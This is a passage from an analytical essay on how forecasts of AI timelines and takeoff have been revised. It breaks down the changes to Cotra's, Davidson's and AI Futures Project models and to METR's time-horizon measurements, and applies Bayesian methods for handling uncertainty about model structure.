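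Comparing the effects of data and structure since 2020 also requires running Cotra's equations on the new data. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's date close to current forecasts, but does not run the equations to check. A rough calculation supports the argument. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, so reaching 10³⁶ requires a 10¹³-fold increase. This takes 23 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 13 years at 10.7-fold. The measured growth rates therefore bring the date forward by about ten years even if AI never helps with research. Davidson's new equations brought it forward by about the same amount with the old data.

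Critics of Cotra's model had mostly attacked its structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted the biological comparisons and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. By early 2026 this had not happened, and effective compute was still a useful measure. Marius Hobbhahn came closer to the actual problem. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he guessed that algorithms were improving faster than she had estimated, and he criticised the model for treating such rates as single numbers instead of uncertain ranges. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

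### The five-year delay of December 2025

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved the dates later. With Lifland's parameters at their median values, the April 2025 model had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 using an accelerating time-horizon trend, or September 2028 using an exponential one. The new model, which also uses an accelerating trend, forecast December 2031. That is about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second.

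The group gave approximate sizes for the causes of the five-year delay:

| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Less effect from AI's help with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure and a coding error |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year | Structure |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Input projections |
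| Other parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year | Re-estimation, including 0.6 years from observed progress |

The two years in the first row reflect both the missing diminishing returns and the April model's overestimate of how much AI would help before the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug in the code, and the other half from the method the modellers chose for filling in the intermediate values.

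The group did not say how the two years divide between diminishing returns and the excess help. If diminishing returns caused all of the delay, the first two rows contain three years of structural revision. If the excess help caused all of it, one of those three years came from the bug and two were structural. Structural revision therefore accounts for between 40% and 60% of the five-year delay.

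"Modelling improvements" fairly describes the source of those three years, if the term includes fixing a bug, but not of the whole delay. Slower input projections also contributed, and the group did not say how far these reflected news about chips and hiring and how far they reflected a second look at old information. Only 0.6 years of the delay is clearly due to new evidence, which showed that the time horizon for 80% success had grown more slowly than expected. Even that figure may overstate the effect of the evidence as a whole, because it leaves out a strong result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the time horizon for 50% success.

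The group's own figures therefore support its claim that the improvements mattered more than new evidence. Even if all of the parameter changes and input projections counted as new evidence, they would account for two years, compared with three for the improvements.

But these figures are not a four-run split, which the group did not publish. The causes also interact. The bug exaggerates AI's early help, which distorts the forecast more in a model without diminishing returns, because the extra speed then lasts indefinitely. The bug would therefore account for more of the delay if the modellers corrected it before adding diminishing returns rather than after.

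The most useful missing run is the April model with December's data and input projections, because it would show what someone who still preferred the old equations should have believed. The breakdown suggests that this run would delay the superhuman coder by about half a year to two years, to somewhere between mid-2027 and early 2029. Titotal could read the April code, so the obstacle was probably the work involved more than any lost files.

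The December model's two main structural additions would also have been justified before any of the 2025 data came in. Davidson's 2023 model already included diminishing returns to software research and allowed a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold research back, but the April model did neither.

The expected takeoff became slower at the same time, mainly because of the new way of calculating *b*. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April median. Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because the new model lets computing power keep growing during takeoff, so progress can continue even if software improvements slow. The group had almost no new observations of takeoff, and the historical records it used for AI's progress in other skills were relevant only because of the new model's structure.

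### April 2026: new results and a new measuring instrument

By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again, by about a year and a half. The equations had hardly changed, so this was a re-estimate. Kokotajlo's forecast moved to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Part of the change came from METR's new version of its test. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of tasks rises from 170 to 228. METR more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models. These are the doubling times for the 50% time horizon:

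| Models released | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is nearly unchanged partly because METR reused the earliest models' old results in both columns instead of retesting them. The trend in the second row became steeper because older models did worse on the new test and newer ones did better. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two tests measure slightly different trends.

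When METR changed the test, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 5.4 months (165 days) to 4.3 (131 days). Over ten equal doublings, that difference brings a date forward by 340 days. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. The new test could account for most of these cuts, although both forecasters also cited new models that continued the fast trend and a closer analysis of earlier results. They did not publish the doubling time they would have chosen with the new models and the old test. Their forecasts also use the 80% time horizon, for which the new test's effect may differ.

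Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which had a smaller effect. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which is just over six months at four months per doubling, and less if successive doublings get shorter. Lifland did not make this change, and his forecast moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, which is further evidence that the lower requirement was not the main cause.

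METR had also corrected an error in its own model that March. To calculate a time horizon, it fits a curve to each AI's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old procedure penalized steep curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing this penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% but generally raised their 80% time horizons. Such corrections look like changes in AI ability to anyone who sees only the published numbers.

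The 80% time horizon depends heavily on β. If h is 12 hours, the chance of success is 80% for tasks of about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6, and for tasks of 2.1 hours when β is 0.8. Oddly, better results on short tasks can lower the 50% time horizon by making the fitted curve steeper. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

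For forecasting, an error that affects every model equally matters less than one that affects the trend. If all time horizons were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would delay a forecast by one doubling, or about four months. But several of the problems METR describes are worst for the most capable models, which have passed most of the tasks, and errors of this kind can make progress appear to speed up. Restricting the test to non-public tasks, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 40% but changed most other models' by no more than 10%.

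The larger set of tasks solved the problem only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of the tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### August 2026: more new structure, little change in the dates

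In August the modellers changed much more of the model's structure than they had in April, but the dates moved only about half a year earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030.

The main structural change was to add the uplift and revenue methods to the one based on time horizons. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three gave similar dates, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls "a somewhat encouraging sign". The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts, because all three methods use the same equations and input projections for the growth of effective compute. Kokotajlo also chose many of the parameters by judgement. The forecasters tried to set parameters without looking at the results, but they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards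 their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting the uplift parameters.

The evidence about uplift also varied widely. A METR study had found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic that April, the average answer was 4. Kokotajlo chose 2. In the simple uplift model, with Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, the starting value makes a large difference:

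| Uplift in August 2026 | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04 (lowest figure from METR's study) | 44 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 13 months |

The doubling time was partly a judgement too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift above 1 had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's latest model was ahead of the company's longer trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. Uplift measures what the forecast is about more directly than the time horizon does, but the available measurements of it are poorer.

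The individual changes may have been larger than the small net change, because they moved the dates in opposite directions. Correcting the approximation for AI's present contribution to research made the dates later, while other changes made them earlier. The group published results for the separate ways of estimating the requirement, but did not fully separate the effects of new structure from those of new evidence. Its decision to make the dates conditional on there being no slowdown from non-technical causes may also have moved some of them earlier.

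The effect of the added training runs on the takeoff forecast was easier to identify, because the group showed its forecasts with and without them. Adding the runs, which no new data had prompted, made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland's new estimates of research taste, which did draw on new data, shifted the forecast toward faster takeoff.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project published its April 2025 model together with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Checking the scenario's predictions gives another way to forecast, which depends less on the model's equations. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each measurable quantity was progressing relative to the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions,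 such as the spread of coding agents, were on pace.

The individual results differed greatly:

- **Coding tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
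- **Uplift.** AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what it had been at the start.
- **Time horizon.** Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the group had originally shared, which it had drawn incorrectly.

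The uplift result shows that the 65% depends on more than events. If the starting value was too high, the shortfall against the scenario arises partly because the forecasters revised their own estimate. The figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this method a worse guide.

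The grade improved during 2026. A preliminary figure for July was about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. Faster progress explains part of the improvement, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 ones for coding tests, which had been among the worst. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo used this extrapolation as a further check and moved the model's date one month earlier.

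Grading tests the scenario's account of the near future much better than it tests the model's structure. The April model left out diminishing returns and overstated how much AI would help research, but these errors made little difference in 2025, because AI was not yet contributing much. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon's pace would have been between 0.66 and 1.04 times the forecast if graded against the December model. A year of results therefore gave little reason to prefer the new equations, even though those equations put the superhuman coder five years later. The results also cannot show whether takeoff will be fast or slow, since neither the scenario nor the model had it starting by then. At the same 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, but this assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will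 slow takeoff equally.

The table sorts the revisions by cause. The second column gives the change in each model's milestone date, and the milestones differ between models.

| Revision | Change in date | Main causes | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) to Davidson (2023) | 10 years earlier | Mostly structure, with some change in input projections and a stricter definition | About 3 years, on Davidson's definition |
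| Crox's update of Davidson's model (2025) | 11–12 years earlier | Measured growth rates and a training requirement set partly by judgement, with the same structure | Shorter, on Davidson's definition |
| April to December 2025 | 5 years later | Structure 2–3 years, coding error up to 1, input projections 1, parameters 1 | Slower, mostly because of structure |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | New results, METR's new test and re-estimated parameters, with almost the same structure | Slightly faster with Kokotajlo's parameters |
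| April to August 2026 | About half a year earlier | New structure, new evidence and a clarified condition, with no published split | Somewhat slower once the model included retraining |

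## How far to trust a model that has been heavily rewritten

Two readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model reacted in opposite ways to its later dates. One wrote that such a delay "makes me lose some trust in your forecasting capabilities". The other, a physician, approved of changing a conclusion because the model's structure had improved, and compared this to how good medical risk models develop. A third response is to rely on what several differently built models agree on, rather than on the dates from any single model.

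### Three responses to a large rewrite

A sceptical reader can argue that a forecast that moves by years without much new evidence mostly reflects the modellers' choices. Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay clearly came from new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations, but their medians for the Automated Coder have stayed about two years apart because they choose different parameters.

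Modellers who are free to choose how they build a model can also find patterns that do not exist. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes simulations that applied 114 model-building strategies to random data in which nothing predicted the outcome. The average p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good, should have been 0.5. It was below 0.01 for every strategy that selected its variables automatically.

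The physician's side can reply that people who give up an explicit model still use one, but nobody can inspect it. Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland admits to having forgotten exactly why, and suggests faster progress than expected and time spent with people who had shorter timelines. By contrast, the December 2025 delay came with a list of causes and the size of each one's effect. titotal and others could find errors in the April model because its code was public. Unaided judgement also shifts without new evidence. Another forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, compared dates with the group's, then withdrew the comparison on reconsideration and conceded that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

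This is a strong argument for publishing models, but a weaker one for believing them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly went with the new model's dates despite an intuition that AI was moving faster. Within four months, rapid progress in coding had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. So far, the intuition has held up better than the model.

Relying on agreement between models makes a forecast less dependent on one group's choices. The 17 epidemic models that Shea and colleagues compared gave different numbers of infections but ranked the policies similarly, so a county could have used the ranking. Models of AI progress also give roughly similar dates, though their forecasts of what happens afterwards differ much more. Crox's update of Davidson's model put full automation in late 2028, METR's simple model put nearly complete automation of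 AI research in about 2032, and Epoch AI's GATE gives 2034 for AGI with its median parameters. These models define the milestone differently, but all three place it within about a decade.

Different models can still share an error, and Draper gives an example. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University compared oil price forecasts from ten leading models. Under the group's main scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these. The group had also run 11 other scenarios, one of which resembled what happened, but its report concentrated on the main one. The models agreed partly because all ten had been given the same assumptions.

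### Adding the disagreement between structures to the uncertainty

Draper's general complaint is that statisticians allow for uncertainty about a model's parameters but then treat its structure as if they knew it to be correct. The remedy is to average the forecasts from several structures, weighting each by its probability. The uncertainty of that average follows from a standard rule:

total variance = average variance within the structures + variance between their central forecasts

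Suppose two equally likely model structures forecast a milestone, one for 2028 and the other for 2032, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance within each structure is 4. The average of the two forecasts is 2030, and each is 2 years away from it, so the variance between them is also 4. The total variance is 8, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 years, compared with the 2 years that someone using only one structure would report.

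Improvements to the model accounted for about three years of the December 2025 delay. If two structures gave forecasts three years apart and were equally likely to be right, including both would raise a standard deviation of 2 years to 2.5. But the April model left out diminishing returns by mistake, so few people would now give it an even chance of being right. Giving it a weight of 20% raises the standard deviation only to 2.3. The discarded structure therefore matters less than the next one. The size of past structural revisions is a rough guide to how far another revision might move the forecast.

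The weights are harder to justify than the arithmetic. Draper points out that there are far too many possible structures to choose among them all using data. Fully describing the probabilities for ten yes-or-no observations takes 1,023 numbers, while assuming that the observations are independent and have the same chance of a yes takes only one. So modellers always have to rule out most structures in advance.

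The standard deviation is also a poor summary when a forecast has a long tail. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Averaging the probabilities for each date is better. If one model structure gives a 70% chance by 2030 and an equally likely one gives 30%, the combined chance is 50%.

### Structures that nobody has thought of

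Draper's average covers only the model structures on the list. The household that discovered its heat pump's efficiency curve had reserved no probability for it, and had to decide afterwards how much it should have assigned. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is not yet on the list. When somebody proposes a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the old theories keep their proportions to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives one structure 50%, another 30% and the catch-all 20%. If a third structure then appears and the forecaster gives it 15%, the first two stay at 50% and 30%, and the catch-all drops to 5%.

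No formula sets the size of the reserve. The philosopher John Earman, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn follow, recommended a mind that is open, "but not so open that your brain falls out". In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), he pointed out that if every new theory takes its probability from what remains of the reserve, later theories start with less and less. In the example, a fourth structure could get no more than 5%, however good it was. A forecaster whose model has needed several rewrites should therefore refill the reserve.

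A flexible list also has a drawback. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that the 2016 proposal loses ordinary Bayesian reasoning's guarantee that predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on the list. The guarantee can fail when false theories are added endlessly, each designed to fit the data already collected. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new theory no credit for old evidence. For a modeller, this means judging a new structure only by data that arrive after its publication. The rule is strict, because a good theory can explain old data without having been designed to, but it protects against equations written to fit those data.

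A catch-all also makes no predictions, so forecasters have to guess what an unknown structure would imply. In August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. A forecaster could get the same figures by giving the model a weight of 75% and unknown structures 25%, if the unknown structures implied a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Halstead did not calculate them this way, and other combinations would also work. Writing an adjustment in this form shows how much the forecaster distrusts the model.

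For takeoff, Halstead also required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a quarter of the simulations, in case the forecasting model had left out steps that take time. Until that month, it had ignored the time needed to retrain an AI model.

Lifland's allowance for model error has the longest record. In April 2025 the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, partly to allow for the model "being confused" or missing something. The next model moved the date to December 2031, so the allowance had been in the right direction. In December 2025 Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, by about a year and a half, for the Automated Coder. Lifland's median has since moved from early 2032 to January 2030, which is earlier than even the December model's unadjusted date.

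An allowance for error can justify an earlier date as well as a later one. In January 2026, Lifland's expected date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because Lifland expected a faster takeoff. In August, Lifland kept a smaller allowance for the Automated Coder, reasoning that the new model had been tested more thoroughly than the old one.

### Testing a forecaster's revisions

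A forecaster who expects to push a date back next month should push it back now. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test, which a forecast passes if its past revisions don't predict the direction of the next one. He found that many published forecasts failed because forecasters absorbed surprises gradually and so revised in the same direction several times in a row.

In 2021 Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test of the size of revisions. For an event with probability p, it uses two quantities:

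movement = sum of (new probability − previous probability)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance, and a test result will change that to either 80% or 20% with equal probability. The movement, measured as the squared change in the forecast, will be 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a forecast probability p, will fall by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

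Now suppose the forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back to 50% again. The total movement is 0.36, but the uncertainty has not fallen. Bad luck could produce this record, though it looks like overreaction. Suppose that at 80% there is a 60% chance that the next news makes the milestone certain, and at 20% there is a 60% chance that it rules the milestone out. Otherwise, the forecast returns to 50%. Every step then obeys Bayes' rule, and the chance of two complete swings away from 50% and back is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Because that many rational forecasters would have a record this erratic, the test needs many forecasts.

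Both tests apply to probabilities and averages, but not directly to medians. If a milestone has a constant 7% chance of arriving each year, its median date is always about ten years away. Each year it doesn't arrive, the median moves a year later. The forecaster has made no mistake, because the chance that the milestone would have arrived that year balances the delay.

The table below shows the median AGI forecasts that Lifland collected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

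| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
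| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2028. Altogether it had moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier twice. If each change were equally likely to repeat or reverse the direction of the one before, there would be two or fewer reversals about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence of the gradual adjustment Nordhaus described. Some of the changes are tiny, and Lifland inferred the two oldest dates from Kokotajlo's 30% and 40% chances of human-level AI by 2040. The fall from 2050 to 2030 may also partly reflect a change of question, because the November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

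The movement test requires the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median of 2027 implied a chance of about 50% in early 2025. Lifland gave Kokotajlo's figure as 20% in the AXRP interview, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update noted a change from 25% to 23%. The path from 50% to 20% to 25% to 23% has a movement of 0.093 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.073, which suggests slight overreaction. But if Kokotajlo passed through 40% on the way from 50% to 20%, the movement drops to 0.053, which suggests underreaction, so one missing entry could reverse the result. The August figure also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it may not describe the same event.

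Lifland's path is not an independent test either, because he and Kokotajlo influence each other. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 was mainly a response to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing from benchmark results. The causes of the changes are more informative than their pattern. In 2022, Lifland changed his forecast after underestimating AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. From late 2024 to November 2025, early versions of the models, corrections to them and their replacement prompted much of the movement, first towards earlier dates and then towards later ones.

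The AI Futures Project told a reader in December that another year of data ought to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise if progress was slower. Growth in computing power and staff will eventually slow, so a later date also spreads the remaining possibilities over more years. Another reader, commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together even as the dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Evidence strong enough to settle the choice of parameters would have brought the forecasts together, so the 2026 data appear to have moved both without resolving their disagreement.

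### Whether the three methods of August 2026 were independent

Kokotajlo found it striking that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods had given nearly the same date for the Automated Coder "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. How much confidence the agreement justifies depends on how far the methods' errors go together. If three estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then

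variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (1 + 2ρ) / 3

If the three methods are uncorrelated, averaging them cuts the standard deviation to 58% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it only to 93%, so the three methods are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the three methods, but it is probably high. The methods share equations and parameters set by the same people, and they rely heavily on one company, Anthropic. Its models helped to steepen the time-horizon trend, its staff gave the highest estimates of uplift, and its sales had been growing about tenfold a year. A temporary burst of progress at Anthropic would therefore bring all three forecast dates forward.

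The methods have some separate weaknesses. Readers of the AI Futures Project's update objected that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and that competition could hold revenue down while ability rises. Neither problem affects the time horizon. The methods' agreement is therefore some evidence, but only about the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, the one quantity they estimate separately. It doesn't support the model's equations for diminishing returns or its takeoff forecast.

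### Comparing takeoff with the other fields

*A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure*, a paper on environmental models, distinguishes predictions that modellers can check against data on the same quantity from extrapolations beyond the available data. For extrapolations, it recommends using several conceptual models and examining the quality of the knowledge behind each one (its "pedigree"). Forecasts of takeoff are extrapolations, and they compare badly with forecasts in the other fields.

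| Subject | Independent tests | Speed of feedback | Separate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Past climates (the ice age exposed a fault in CESM2) and satellite data | Decades for future warming | About 19 modelling centres in one comparison, some with shared code |
| GDP and inflation | Each new official figure | Months | Many central banks, public bodies and private forecasters |
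| Epidemics | Deaths and hospital admissions | Weeks | Dozens in the US forecast hub |
| AI timelines | New measurements of AI's abilities and uplift | Months for these measurements, years for the milestones | A handful, with some shared equations |
| AI takeoff | A few estimates of how much AI speeds up research | Mostly unavailable until takeoff begins | Fewer still |

Takeoff models are most useful for showing what follows from an assumption, such as a value of *b* below 1. Their central dates deserve much less weight than those of a timelines model, because there is no earlier takeoff to test them on. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on timelines. Climate scientists wait decades for outcomes too, but they can test a model on a past ice age. The natural rate of interest, which nobody can observe, is a closer comparison, but economists at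 least have many separate estimates of it.

### What recent scoring adds

Forecasts of near-term progress do have a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

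Todd's own forecasts were also often too slow, for a reason similar to the OBR's difficulty with productivity. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower trend. The faster trend continued. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports a similar error. Its author predicted the year's time horizons in mid-January, and by early March the prediction already looked too low.

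Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although events have lagged somewhat behind it. It even underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This record is a reason not to ignore the scenario, but it supports Kokotajlo's judgement more than the April 2025 timelines model. Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the model came later and mainly set out their reasoning. Kokotajlo had held that median since 2022.

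Results from a larger exercise were more mixed. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
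| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had put transformative AI around 2050, came third. Someone whose early model gave a poor forecast can evidently still forecast well later. But the survey was not a fully independent check on the AI Futures Project, because Lifland settled the results and chose the scoring method.

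In the survey discussed in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the benchmark forecasts were about right. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored at least as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of accurate predictions supports the later dates just as much. This undermines the inference, which the piece calls naive, that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date.

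## When to re-run a model, when to re-estimate it and when to rebuild it

Most new observations are about as likely under one model of AI progress as under another, so forecasters can run them through their existing equations. Occasionally, something happens that was very unlikely under their model. They then have to work out whether the observation, the parameters or the equations are wrong, often while readers are waiting for a new predicted date. This is easier if they agreed beforehand on rules for deciding.

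### A procedure for updating

1. Re-run the model on a fixed schedule. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to do this every quarter. Forecasters who update only when something striking happens will give striking evidence too much weight.
2. At each re-run, write down which observations the model makes unlikely over the next period, in both directions. In a simulation, this means counting the runs in which each one occurs. Write down who will measure it and how.
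3. If one of these observations occurs, check the measurement first, then the parameters and only then the structure.
4. After a rebuild, publish the old and new versions side by side until later data favour one of them, as the Atlanta Fed did with its gold adjustment.

The third step starts by checking the measurement, because if that was wrong, the model can stay as it is. Re-estimating the parameters comes next, since it keeps the equations and most of what people have learned about their past errors. Changing the equations comes last because it loses much of that record. A modeller can also nearly always find an equation that fits an odd reading, so changing the equations first risks building a faulty measurement into the model.

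A robustness check can show that some of a model's outputs are more reliable than others. METR calculates time horizons as if the time a person needs for each task were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that would move a forecast by about five months.

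False alarms are common when forecasters watch many quantities. If a correct model gives each of 20 independent events a 4% chance, there is a 56% chance that at least one will occur. Forecasters should therefore respond to a surprise by running the checks before they consider a rebuild.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger of this kind, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

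It was hard to decide whether Anthropic had reached the factor of two. The company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below that factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the decision to whoever writes the summary. A better rule would be to act once the probability that the factor exceeds two reaches a set level, such as one in four.

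### How much one surprise should count

Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in one model and 20% in a rival. The first model gives an event a 4% chance, the rival gives it a 30% chance, and the event then happens.

| | Starting confidence | Chance of the event | Product | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 4% | 0.032 | 35% |
| Rival | 20% | 30% | 0.060 | 65% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two models' chances for the event. If the rival had given it 8%, the forecaster would still have 67% confidence in the first model. If the rival had also given it 4%, the forecaster's confidence in each model would not change. A forecaster with no rival model has nothing to compare the 4% with, and should treat the surprise as a reason to look for one.

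The table also assumes the forecaster knows the event happened. Suppose instead that the forecaster has only a report of it, which would appear 80% of the time if the event had happened and 10% if it had not. The report then has a 12.8% chance of appearing under the first model (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) and a 31% chance under the rival, so the forecaster ends up 62% confident in the first model instead of 35%. The reliability of the report can therefore matter as much as the size of the surprise.

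### METR's assessment of Anthropic

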